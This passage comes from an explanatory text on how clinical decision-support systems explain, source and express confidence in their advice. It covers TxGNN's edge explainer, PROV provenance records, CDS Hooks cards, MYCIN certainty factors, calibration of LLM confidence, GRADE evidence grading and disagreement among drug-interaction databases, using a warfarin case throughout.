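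The reasoning that the language model writes is further output from the same model, so it is not a trace either. It may mention a path because the path affected the answer or because the prompt asked for reasons. Comparing answers with and without paths across 92 notes shows the average effect of the whole set of paths. To learn whether one path led to one diagnosis, someone would have to remove that path from that patient's prompt and rerun the model, preferably several times because its answers can vary.

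### TxGNN: learning which edges to drop

TxGNN produces a drug suggestion from learned vectors, then identifies which edges in its knowledge graph the model relied on. Huang, Chandak and colleagues built it to suggest existing drugs for diseases with few or no treatments (*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, 2024). It ranks 7,957 drugs across 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. Its graph has about 124,000 nodes and 8 million edges.

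The predictor is a graph neural network. Each node starts with a random vector. In every round, the network computes a message to each node from each neighbour's vector and the type of edge between them. It averages the node's messages for each edge type and adds the results to the node's vector. After several rounds, a drug's vector reflects the genes it acts on, the diseases linked to those genes and so on. If a disease has few edges of its own, TxGNN mixes in the vectors of similar diseases that have more. It then scores the drug and the disease with the three-vector formula above.

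The explainer uses a method called GraphMask. Huang and colleagues leave the trained predictor unchanged and train a small additional network that gives each edge a gate value between 0 and 1. If the value is above 0.5, the message passes. Otherwise, the explainer replaces the message with a fixed vector it has learned for that type of edge, regardless of which neighbour sent the message.

Training gives the gates two aims that pull against each other. They should close on as many edges as possible, and the predictions should stay close to the originals. In simplified form, the problem is:

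minimise the number of open edges, subject to (new prediction − original prediction)² ≤ β

Here β is the amount of change the designers will tolerate. A larger β allows a smaller explanation that matches the model less closely. All the gates start open, because closing edges at random would disturb the predictions so much that training would do nothing but repair them. After training, the remaining edges that connect a drug to a disease form the paths shown on the screen.

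Huang and colleagues tested whether these edges affect the model's performance by comparing its results when it used different parts of the graph. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the correct drug–disease pairs and proposes few wrong ones. A perfect model scores 1.

| Edges the model could use | Share of edges | Precision-recall score |
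|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Only those scored above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Only those scored below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

With only the edges the explainer picked, about a seventh of the total, the model performed almost as well as with all of them. Without those edges it did much worse, even though it had nearly six times as many to work with. This is good evidence that the explainer picks edges the model relies on. There is no such evidence for a path that someone looks up after the fact.

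However, the test applies to the whole set of edges, about 1.2 million (14.9% of 8 million), while a user sees only a handful of paths for one drug and one disease. The predictor might give that drug a high score mainly because of edges elsewhere in the graph, including those of similar diseases, and the average would not show this. A direct check would close only the edges on the displayed path and recompute the score for that pair.

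The test also doesn't show that the path is the only one. If a model could reach the same score through either of two separate sets of edges, the gates may keep one set and drop the other, because they are trained to close as many edges as possible. The explanation would still pass. Small details of the graph could determine which set is kept. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by making random changes to the graph and measuring how much the edge scores changed. GraphMask's scores were more stable than those of the three other methods they tried.

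Whether the path is medically true is a separate matter again. If an edge in the graph is wrong and the model depends on it, a faithful explainer should display that edge. Huang and colleagues compared the paths for three rare diseases with the medical literature. One of these diseases makes the body retain too much water because of a mutation in a gene called AVPR2. TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite, a drug that widens blood vessels, with this path:

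the disease → AVPR2 → congestive heart failure → NPR1 → amyl nitrite

NPR1 is another gene involved in the body's water balance, and Huang and colleagues argue that raising its activity could counteract the retention. That makes the path a reasonable hypothesis, but it passes through heart failure, a different disease. Shared genes are not enough to show that the drug would help a patient with this disease; that would require a study in patients.

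One path can also support opposite conclusions. For Kleefstra syndrome, a genetic disorder that delays development, TxGNN's top suggestion was the sleeping pill zolpidem. The path runs through GABRG2, a gene for part of the receptor that the drug acts on. This would ordinarily be a reason for caution, since a sedative seems a poor choice for a child with an underactive brain. Huang and colleagues read it as a reason in favour, because zolpidem has temporarily woken some patients with severe brain injuries. The path doesn't show whether the drug would help or harm, so the clinician has to judge that.

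### Choosing which path to show

There are often several valid paths, and the choice of which to show can affect what a doctor does. If the screen shows only the path through gut bacteria and vitamin K, she might reasonably conclude that switching to amoxicillin would achieve little, because many antibiotics disrupt gut bacteria. Only the path through CYP2C9 explains why the software recommends a switch, because it gives her a reason to expect the two drugs to differ. That expectation fits the Ontario study, which found no significant association for amoxicillin.

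The shortest path may not be the most useful. Many medical graphs contain direct edges such as (drug, interacts with, drug), so a search for the shortest connection between sulfamethoxazole and warfarin may return a single step that repeats the warning. Ranking paths by relevance to the patient, as DR.KNOWS does, or by importance to the model, as TxGNN does, avoids this problem. But the two rankings can differ, because an edge can be very important to the model but uninformative to the doctor, for instance if it places a disease in a broad category.

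A complete trace of a rule includes housekeeping conditions. One of MYCIN's rules checked that the patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, only to avoid asking about drinking when the patient was a child. Clancey's program removed such conditions and those that only set the context, which left a single finding to explain in most of the rules. The shorter explanation is much easier to read, but a designer may remove something that matters, such as the date of the medication list in the warfarin trace.

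TxGNN lets the user make part of this decision by setting the minimum score an edge needs to appear on screen. Raising the threshold leaves fewer paths, but the good result in the table above was for all edges scoring over 0.5, and a higher threshold may hide some that the prediction depends on.

The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that rated the complexity of each rule and concept and the importance of each concept, then adjusted its explanations to the user's expertise. A pharmacist might need only "inhibits CYP2C9", while a medical student would also need to know that the enzyme breaks down warfarin. MYCIN's simpler solution was to let the doctor ask WHY repeatedly and get one more step of the reasoning each time. The program kept the whole trace even if no one asked to see it.

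## How a suggestion is tied to guidelines, papers and patient data

The trace of Rule 12 shows that the software found an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and a warfarin entry on the woman's medication list. A doctor who doubts the advice may also want to know what Rule 12 is based on and how warfarin got onto the list. Knowledge provenance links the suggestion, through the rule, to a guideline and the studies behind it. Patient-data provenance links the suggestion to the record entries that triggered it and the people who made them. There can be an error in one of these chains even when the other is correct.

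The doctor can check the patient's data much more easily than the published knowledge. She can simply ask the woman whether she still takes warfarin. Reading the studies takes longer, and *Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians can spare only two or three minutes for a literature search in the middle of a decision. She mostly depends on someone else, such as the pharmacist who maintains the hospital's rules, to have checked the knowledge chain.

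In *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*, Curcin (2016) argues that users should be able to look up any action in a health data system and find the data, the exact software versions and the people involved. This requires the software to record that history as it runs.

### A provenance record for the warfarin case

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general format for provenance records called PROV. *Provenance Data Management in Health Information Systems*, a systematic review of 17 studies, found that it was among the most widely used W3C provenance models. Moreau and Missier (2013) define its three building blocks in *PROV-DM*. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a rule. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some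 responsibility for an entity or activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Two relations do most of the work here. "Was derived from" links an entity to an earlier one that it was based on, and "was attributed to" links an entity to an agent. In slightly simplified notation, part of the record for the woman on warfarin might look like this:

```
used(check_4May2026, rule12_version3)
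used(check_4May2026, antibiotic_order)
used(check_4May2026, warfarin_entry_Mar2026)
wasGeneratedBy(advice, check_4May2026)

// knowledge
wasDerivedFrom(advice, rule12_version3)
wasDerivedFrom(rule12_version3, decision_table)
wasAttributedTo(rule12_version3, pharmacist)

// patient data
wasDerivedFrom(advice, warfarin_entry_Mar2026)
wasDerivedFrom(warfarin_entry_Mar2026, warfarin_entry_Feb2024)
wasAttributedTo(warfarin_entry_Mar2026, nurse)
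wasAttributedTo(warfarin_entry_Feb2024, family_doctor)
```

The check on 4 May is the activity. The advice, the rule, the decision table, the order and the two warfarin entries are entities, and the pharmacist, the nurse and the family doctor are agents.

The rule trace gave the date of the warfarin entry as 11 March, which looks recent. The longer record shows that a nurse copied the entry that day from one the family doctor had made two years earlier. The record doesn't show that a cardiologist had since stopped the drug, but a doctor who sees that the entry is a copy has a reason to ask whether the patient still takes it.

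A process can use something without its result deriving from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who uses some paint in a mixture but never applies it to the canvas, so the picture does not derive from it. PROV has no test for when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record has to decide. A rule interpreter can decide automatically, because the trace identifies the entries that the advice depended on. The check may have read the woman's whole medication list, but only the warfarin entry made a condition of Rule 12 true.

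### Sources on rules, edges and whole answers

A clinician can check different things depending on where the designer attached the source. If the source is attached to a rule, the clinician can compare the rule with the recommendation it came from. For example, the decision table behind Rule 12 also gives advice for patients with no suitable alternative antibiotic, so a doctor who opens the table will see that the rule is correct but incomplete.

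A knowledge graph can store a source for each edge. PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, gives each paper a number, and a graph can store that number beside a triple such as (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9). This lets the doctor check one step of the path, for example whether the researchers measured the inhibition in people or in a test tube. However, the number identifies only the whole paper, so if a text-mining program misread a sentence when extracting the triple, the doctor would have to find that sentence to notice the error.

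An answer is hardest to check when its sources are given only as a list of references at the end. A clinician who asks about warfarin dosing can confirm that the papers exist and are about warfarin, but if the answer recommends cutting the dose by 10–25%, she may have to search all of them to find the source of that figure.

### A system that stores guideline sources and versions

Seneviratne, Das and colleagues extended PROV for clinical guidelines in *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* (2023). They designed their vocabulary, G-Prov, around three questions a clinician might ask: where a treatment suggestion comes from, which publications support it, and how recent it is.

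The researchers tested their approach on an existing set of computer rules for treating type 2 diabetes. The rules drew on guidelines from several organisations, including the American Diabetes Association (ADA), but did not record which guideline each rule came from. The researchers wrote a script to extract the recommendations, evidence grades, supporting sentences and citations from two chapters of the ADA guideline. They then matched recommendations to rules by hand, a medical expert checked the matches, and another script turned the result into a knowledge graph. A clinician who questions a suggestion can see the recommendation behind it, its publication date and the supporting literature.

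These links are weaker than they look because the researchers added them after other people had written the rules. A match shows that an ADA recommendation agrees with the rule, but the rule's author may have used a different organisation's guideline, based on different evidence. Seneviratne and colleagues also built a form that avoids this uncertainty by having developers enter the source while they write or edit a rule.

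Seneviratne and colleagues' work on breast cancer shows why the version of a guideline matters. Doctors describe how advanced a cancer is by its stage, and in the United States the criteria for staging come from a manual now in its eighth edition. The seventh edition used only the tumour's size, the number of nearby lymph nodes affected and whether the cancer had spread. The eighth adds the tumour's grade and biological markers such as hormone receptors. The researchers extracted 19 criteria from the seventh edition and 407 from the eighth, and built a separate model of each edition. Their software lets the user switch between editions, and shows the patient's stage under the selected one and whether it has gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

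The software also links stages to recommended tests and treatments, so switching editions can change the advice even though nothing about the patient has changed. A clinician could not tell why from a source label without an edition number.

A guideline's evidence may also come from people unlike the patient. Seneviratne and colleagues encoded the study populations of 41 papers cited in the ADA guideline so that clinicians could compare them with their own patients. In the warfarin case, the Ontario study covered only older people, so it is weaker evidence about the woman's risk if she is 40.

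### What fits on a card

Most clinicians would see this information, if at all, on a small panel in the patient's record. HL7's *CDS Hooks* is a standard for such panels, which it calls cards. At set moments, such as when a doctor signs an order, the record system sends patient data to a decision support service, which can reply with one or more cards. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* describes CAREPATH, a project that used the standard to turn a guideline for patients with several long-term conditions into suggestions for their care plans.

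A card for the woman on warfarin might contain:

```
summary           Consider amoxicillin, because this antibiotic can
                  cause bleeding in patients who take warfarin.
detail            Rule 12, version 3. Warfarin entry of 11 March 2026,
                  copied from an entry of 6 February 2024.
source            Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim (decision table)
suggestion        Replace the order with amoxicillin
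links             Show the full rule trace
override reasons  Patient no longer takes warfarin
                  Patient cannot take amoxicillin
```

The summary is required and must be one sentence of fewer than 140 characters, so it has little room for reasons. The detail is optional. Each card has an urgency level, and the record system may hide the detail on non-urgent cards until the doctor clicks to see more.

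A card must also name a source, which should be the primary source of the guidance. Only a label is required, not a web address. HL7's examples include the label "Zika Virus Management", which could be a guideline, and "Lung Cancer Screening Shared Decision Making App", which is the name of a program. A card can therefore comply with the standard without naming any published evidence.

HL7 reserves the source's web address for general information about the organisation or data set behind the advice. Anything specific to the patient, which would include the rule trace, belongs under links. These can open either a web page or an app that receives the patient's details from the record system.

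Override reasons are the choices a doctor sees when she dismisses the card. The service may supply a list and the record system may add its own, but HL7 does not prescribe a standard set. The record system can send the chosen reason back to the service, along with any comment. If the doctor selects "Patient no longer takes warfarin", she has found an error in the patient data behind the suggestion. The service then has a report of the error, but someone still has to correct the medication list in the record system.

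The card has no standard field specifically for the guideline's version or for the record entries that triggered the card. The example puts both in the detail field, which a doctor may never open.

HL7 lists outdated patient data among the safety risks of the standard. The standard's rules for sending data do prevent the service from mistaking an allergy list it did not receive for an empty one. If the service requests the woman's allergies and the record has none, the record system sends an empty result. If the record system does not send the allergies, it leaves the item out, and a service that needs the data and cannot get it any other way has to return an error.

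The current published version of CDS Hooks is 2.0.1. HL7's *Change Log* lists override reasons and feedback as additions in version 2.0. Version 3.0.0 was awaiting publication on 24 November 2026, according to HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026). The gaps described here will remain in that version, because the draft in HL7's *Logical Model* still requires only a label for the source and adds no standard field for a guideline version or for the entries that triggered a suggestion.

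### Citations that a language model writes

Tools based on language models attach citations either while writing an answer or afterwards. In the first method, a program searches for passages relevant to the doctor's question, numbers them and puts them in the model's prompt. The model includes the numbers in its answer, and the program converts them into references. In the second, the model writes the answer first, and a separate program then looks for papers that match it.

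Clinical Evidence Engine, a prototype that Hou and colleagues built, uses the second method. It searches for trial reports relevant to a suggestion that a doctor or another system has already made. The researchers trained a language model to judge whether a clinical question matched the abstract of a trial report, and it was right for 99.4% of the test pairs. But they built the questions from phrases in the abstracts, so a doctor's wording would probably be harder to match. Even a perfect search would not provide provenance, because the trials it finds played no part in producing the suggestion. They may still help the doctor judge whether the suggestion is right, especially if some contradict it.

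Citations written along with the answer are closer to provenance, since the passages were in the model's prompt. In PROV's terms, the writing used those passages, but each sentence may not derive from the passage it cites. The model generates the reference number in the same way as the words around it. It could cite the Ontario study, a real and relevant paper, for a claim about how far the antibiotic raises the INR. The study counted hospital stays for bleeding, so it would not support that claim.

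The source stored with Rule 12 does not change, so a pharmacist can check it once for every doctor who sees the rule. A model writes new citations for each answer, so the doctor reading them may be the first person able to check them. Software can confirm that a cited paper exists and that a quoted sentence appears in it. Confirming that the paper supports the claim is harder, and the audits described later measure how often cited papers do not.

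A disadvantage of the fixed link is that Rule 12 will cite the same decision table until somebody revises it, whereas a tool that searches when the doctor asks can find a trial published last week.

### Old guidelines and withdrawn papers

The ADA revises its diabetes guideline every year, but a hospital's rules stay as they are until someone edits them. A publication date on the screen gives the age of the source without showing whether a newer edition has replaced it. PROV can record that one document is a revision of another:

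```
wasDerivedFrom(guideline_2019, guideline_2018, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

When rules are linked to their source guidelines, a program can list every rule that derives from a superseded edition. If the rules link to individual recommendations, as they do in G-Prov, the program can also compare the old and new wording and flag only the changed recommendations for review. If they link only to the guideline as a whole, someone has to reread it to find the changes.

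A retraction's effect on a rule is hard to trace, because the journal's notice appears with the paper, while the rule usually cites a guideline. To find affected rules, a program has to follow links from the paper to the recommendations that cite it, and from those to the rules. It can't do this if the hospital stored only the guideline's title. If the record is complete, the program can also find the patients for whom the rules fired. People then need to review the affected rules, because other studies may support the same advice.

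A paper can also be wrong without anyone withdrawing it. Curcin cites an attempt by scientists at the drug company Amgen to repeat 53 preclinical cancer studies (research done before any trial in patients), of which they could robustly replicate only six. A graph edge whose only source is such a study may be false even though its PubMed number is valid.

### When every step has a source but the chain is untested

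A path can mislead even if all its edges are true. For example, each of the three edges in the path from sulfamethoxazole through CYP2C9 to warfarin and bleeding could cite a good paper without any of those papers having studied a patient who took both drugs.

One reason the whole can fail is that the effects may be too small to matter. Suppose an enzyme is responsible for a fraction f of the body's removal of drug B, and drug A blocks a fraction i of the enzyme's activity. If nothing else changes, the steady level of drug B is multiplied by

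1 / (1 − f × i)

If the enzyme accounts for 90% of drug B's removal and drug A blocks half the enzyme's activity, the level of drug B is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. If the enzyme accounts for only 10%, the level rises by about 5%, which few doctors would act on. The path from drug A to drug B is the same in both cases. The evidence for its two edges may also come from different settings, such as a test tube for one and healthy volunteers for the other. The calculation assumes that the body does not compensate by removing more of drug B another way.

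The Ontario study provides evidence about the specific combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The study was observational, so the infection rather than the antibiotic might have caused some of the bleeding. The lack of a significant association for amoxicillin makes that less likely, because doctors prescribe amoxicillin for infections too. TxGNN's path to amyl nitrite, by contrast, is still only a hypothesis.

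A designer can show this difference by attaching the Ontario study to the pair of drugs instead of to one of the edges. The screen could then list sources for the individual steps separately from studies of the whole combination, and show clearly when the system has no studies of the combination.

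## What confidence values and severity labels mean

Suppose the card for the woman on warfarin also shows "high" beside the advice to replace her antibiotic with amoxicillin. The doctor could read that word in five ways.

| What "high" might describe | What it would mean for this woman |
|---|---|
| Chance that the suggestion is right | Amoxicillin is probably the better choice for her |
| Score of the path | The path through CYP2C9 ranked above the other paths the program found |
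| Strength of the evidence | Good studies show that the combination causes bleeding |
| Gravity of the harm | If she bleeds, she could die |
| Chance of the harm | She will probably bleed if she takes both drugs |

The answers can differ for the same patient. A bleed in the gut can kill, but it is unlikely. The Ontario study's figure of 3.84 is an odds ratio, so it does not give her own risk. If 1 in 1,000 patients like her would bleed during a course of amoxicillin, about 4 in 1,000 would bleed during a course of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The suggestion could also be wrong despite good evidence, for instance if a cardiologist has already stopped her warfarin.

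### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN's experts gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the rule's conditions should raise or lower belief in its conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program combined their factors:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Suppose one finding supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.6 and another supports it with 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, so the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the findings makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1.

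Under the original definition, a positive certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, so 0.8 does not mean a probability of 80%. Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* gives an example with two diseases. Evidence raises the probability of the first from 80% to 90%, which removes half of the remaining 20 points, so its factor is 0.5. The same evidence raises the second from 20% to 80%, which removes 60 of the remaining 80 points, so its factor is 0.75. MYCIN ranked its conclusions by these factors, so it could put the less probable disease first.

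Adams also found that the combining rule assumes the pieces of evidence are independent, and that this limits the factors an expert can consistently choose. Nobody had told MYCIN's experts about this limit. For example, if a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11, a finding with a factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 8 in 11. A second, independent finding can then have a factor of no more than about 0.04, or the probability would exceed 1.

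Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the combining rule, and proposed a new one. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Heckerman's later article *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives the conversion for evidence in favour of a disease:

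CF = (ratio − 1) / ratio

Certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 2. If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply to give 5, which converts back to a factor of 0.8, the same result MYCIN gets by combining the two factors. But a likelihood ratio measures only how much the odds change. A ratio of 5 raises a 10% probability of disease to 36% and a 50% probability to 83%, and a screen that shows only "0.8" leaves out the starting probability.

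Evidence is often not independent. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports of a disaster that all come from one source. The combining rule counts each report in full. The newer of the woman's two warfarin entries is a copy of the older one, but a program could make the same mistake and treat them as separate evidence that she takes the drug. With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, it would arrive at 0.8.

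Adams thought MYCIN had succeeded despite these faults because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Edward Shortliffe, who had helped devise certainty factors, recommend replacing them with networks that store ordinary probabilities and record which findings depend on which.

### Calibration

A confidence value is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the suggestions marked 80%, about 80% should turn out to be correct. Checking this requires a collection of past suggestions and someone to judge each one. Here is an invented example with 200 suggestions:

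| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The system is overconfident, mainly when its stated confidence is highest. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of suggestions in each row. In this example, the error is (100 × 15 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 0) / 200 = 9 percentage points.

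Confidence values can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. This system was right in 149 of 200 cases, so printing "74.5%" beside every suggestion would have given a calibration error of zero without helping the doctor tell which suggestions to doubt.

Rule 12 doesn't produce a confidence value, because its conditions either match the record or do not. To put "90%" on the card, the hospital could have pharmacists review 100 past cases in which the rule fired and count how often its advice was right. The pharmacists would first have to agree whether "right" means that the two drugs interact or that amoxicillin is the better choice. The drugs may interact in nearly every patient who takes both, while amoxicillin may be the better choice in far fewer.

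### Why a graph score is not a probability

A knowledge-graph score of 0.92 does not necessarily mean a 92% probability. *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Tabacof and Costabello, 2019) tested whether such scores behave like probabilities, using four popular scoring models and three collections of general facts, such as word relations and the birthplaces of famous people. The measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true fact, 0 for a false one). Lower is better. Half the test facts were true, so answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. All 12 combinations of model and collection did worse, scoring from 0.264 to 0.490.

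Fitting a curve to convert each model's scores into observed frequencies improved one model from 0.443 to 0.089 on the word relations. The curve keeps the facts in the same order, so the model had already ranked them well and only its scores were misleading. These models are trained mostly to score true facts above false ones, which they can do without their scores matching any frequency.

Medical graphs pose a further problem because they record only known facts. A missing fact may be false, or nobody may have studied it. Developers therefore create false facts for training by changing one end of a true one, for example by replacing warfarin with a random drug, and they choose how many to create. Tabacof and Costabello point out that calibration is impossible without a base rate, the share of candidates that are true in the setting where people will use the model.

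For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs would work for a disease. A model gives scores above 0.9 to 8 of those 10 and to 40 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 48 high-scoring drugs, or 17%, would work. If the same model were run on a test set with equal numbers of effective and ineffective drugs, about 95% of the high-scoring drugs would work.

Some software also rescales its scores. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a system for finding drugs that act on the proteins involved in a disease. For each protein, the system rescales the scores so that the weakest candidate drug gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. This makes different proteins easier to compare, but the best candidate gets a 1 even if all of them are poor.

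A score called "confidence" is not necessarily the probability that a suggestion is correct. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) presents DrugKLM, in which a language model weighs knowledge graph connections, literature and gene data to give each drug-disease pair a "confidence score". Only a comparison with known outcomes could show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the drug works.

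### Certainty stated by a language model

A language model will give a confidence percentage if asked, but it generates that number the same way as the rest of its text. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions each and asked them to rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. The average calibration error ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

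The average also hid differences between subjects. Across the six models, the error was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital that checked calibration only on the whole set would not know that the percentages were less reliable in some specialties.

Good calibration on ordinary questions may not carry over to cases where every available option is wrong. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, close to its average confidence of 81%. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option for only 19% of the questions and picked a wrong answer for the rest. Its average confidence fell to 69%, but it still gave a wrong answer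 with confidence above 80% on nearly a fifth of all questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did so on 76%.

The test was a little unfair, because the questions still contained all their information and "none of these" would have been a more accurate option. But clinical software can face a similar problem. If the woman no longer takes warfarin, a model that has to choose among three replacement antibiotics has no correct option, but it may still report 90% confidence in one.

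Instead of asking a model to state its confidence, software can sometimes read the probability the model assigned internally to its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) found that these probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for every model tested. For GPT-4o the gain was small, with a Brier score of 0.09 against 0.10.

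### How strong the evidence is

Guideline writers often grade evidence with a system called GRADE. Its four levels, high, moderate, low and very low, describe how certain reviewers are about an effect, for instance that it is large enough to matter to patients. Reviewers can be highly certain that a drug makes almost no difference, so a "high" rating doesn't mean that a treatment works well.

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies with a low one. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, reviewers may lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, imprecise, inconsistent or indirect (about different patients, treatments or outcomes), or if unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. They may raise it if, for example, the effect is large or grows with the dose.

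The Ontario study is observational, so its evidence on bleeding would start at low certainty. Reviewers might consider raising that rating because the odds ratio of 3.84 is large, but *Core GRADE 4* (2025) describes this step for pooled results from well-conducted studies, and the Ontario figure comes from one study. The warning can therefore describe a serious harm even though the evidence for it is of low certainty.

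Reviewers assess each important outcome separately. For the woman on warfarin, one outcome is bleeding and another is whether the antibiotic cures her infection, and the evidence for the two may differ. If they want a single rating for the whole body of evidence, they usually take the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

High-certainty evidence about a population doesn't establish that the advice suits a particular patient. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) tells reviewers to consider how relative and absolute effects may differ between groups of patients. Suppose the Ontario ratio applies equally to an 85-year-old who has bled before and to a healthy 40-year-old. If their risks on another antibiotic are 10 in 1,000 and 0.5 in 1,000, the combination raises them to about 37 and 2 in 1,000, so the older patient has much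 more to gain from a switch. Amoxicillin is still a bad suggestion for a patient who is allergic to it, however certain the evidence about warfarin is.

### OpenEvidence's letter grades

OpenEvidence (2026), which runs a medical search engine for clinicians, announced EvidenceGrade on 10 July. This feature grades the published evidence behind answers from the company's language model. The company says EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE and extends grading to the many questions that no formal review has covered.

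Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* describes how it works. The software first decides whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores each retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. A model weighs the designs of the studies, their consistency and precision, and how directly they apply to the question. The result is one of five letters:

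- A: the best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, well-conducted prospective cohorts or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
- B: suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples or observational evidence for a question about treatment.
- C: weaker sources, such as expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations.
- D: case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from mechanisms.
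- U: no grade possible.

EvidenceGrade's letters don't correspond exactly to GRADE's levels. A well-conducted prospective cohort study can get an A, but would start at low in GRADE. EvidenceGrade also gives one letter to a whole answer, so a doctor can't tell whether the evidence on bleeding is weaker than the evidence on curing the infection. The D grade is useful for labeling graph paths. TxGNN's suggestion of amyl nitrite rests on a chain of genes, and a doctor who saw a D would know that the suggestion is based on reasoning from mechanisms, whatever score the drug received.

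OpenEvidence describes the feature as a starting point and a complement to formal reviews. Its announcement gives no figures on how often the letters agree with those of expert reviewers.

A grade for the evidence also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) describes a question-answering tool that scores the two separately. In one example about salicylic acid, the evidence scored only 1, partly because it concerned a different concentration and an unrelated condition. The answer scored 3 because it explained the chemistry correctly and stated that there was no direct comparison. An answer can also be poor when the evidence is strong, for example if a model misreports an excellent trial.

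### Severity, likelihood and documentation

Drug-interaction databases grade how severe the effects of a combination could be. *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* explains the four main grades in Micromedex, a commercial database. "Contraindicated" means patients should not take the drugs together. "Major" means the interaction may threaten life or require treatment to prevent serious effects. "Moderate" interactions may worsen the patient's condition or require a change in therapy, and "minor" ones have limited effects.

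A "major" label describes how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is. An interaction that kills 1 patient in 100,000 and one that kills 1 in 100 could both be major. The top grade, "contraindicated", is harder to interpret because it is an instruction and takes into account both the likelihood and the severity of the harm.

Micromedex rates the quality of the documentation on a separate scale, described in the veterinary study *Comparing Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Companion Animal Medications*. "Excellent" means that controlled studies have clearly established the interaction. "Good" means that experts strongly suspect it but controlled studies are lacking. "Fair" means that the documentation is poor, but experts suspect the interaction on pharmacological grounds. In *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications*, fewer than half of the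 724 interactions that Micromedex listed had good or excellent documentation.

A drug interaction can be rated as severe on limited evidence, or as minor on strong evidence. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from two databases. Micromedex rated the interaction between amiodarone, a heart drug, and clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug, as major, based on fair evidence. Lexicomp rated the interaction between aspirin and calcium carbonate, an antacid, as minor, based on excellent evidence.

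### How often databases disagree

Shareef and colleagues ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates, each including an anticoagulant, through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together, the databases flagged 1,143 drug pairs. Of these, 799 (70%) were flagged by only one database and 107 (9%) by all three.

For those 107 pairs, Micromedex gave the grade "major" to 65, Drugs.com to 24 and Lexicomp to 17. All three gave the same grade to 39 pairs, so they disagreed on the other 68 (64%). The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For severity it was 0.16. Some of the disagreements were wide:

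| Pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Minor, no action |
| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
| Diclofenac and rivaroxaban | Major, monitor | Minor, monitor | Moderate, monitor |

The three databases each assign a different severity grade to the combination of diclofenac, a painkiller, and rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant, but they give the same advice. For the other two pairs, a doctor would act differently depending on which database the hospital had bought.

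The researchers had to convert each database's terms to a common scale, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also did not check which patients were harmed, so the study cannot show which database was right.

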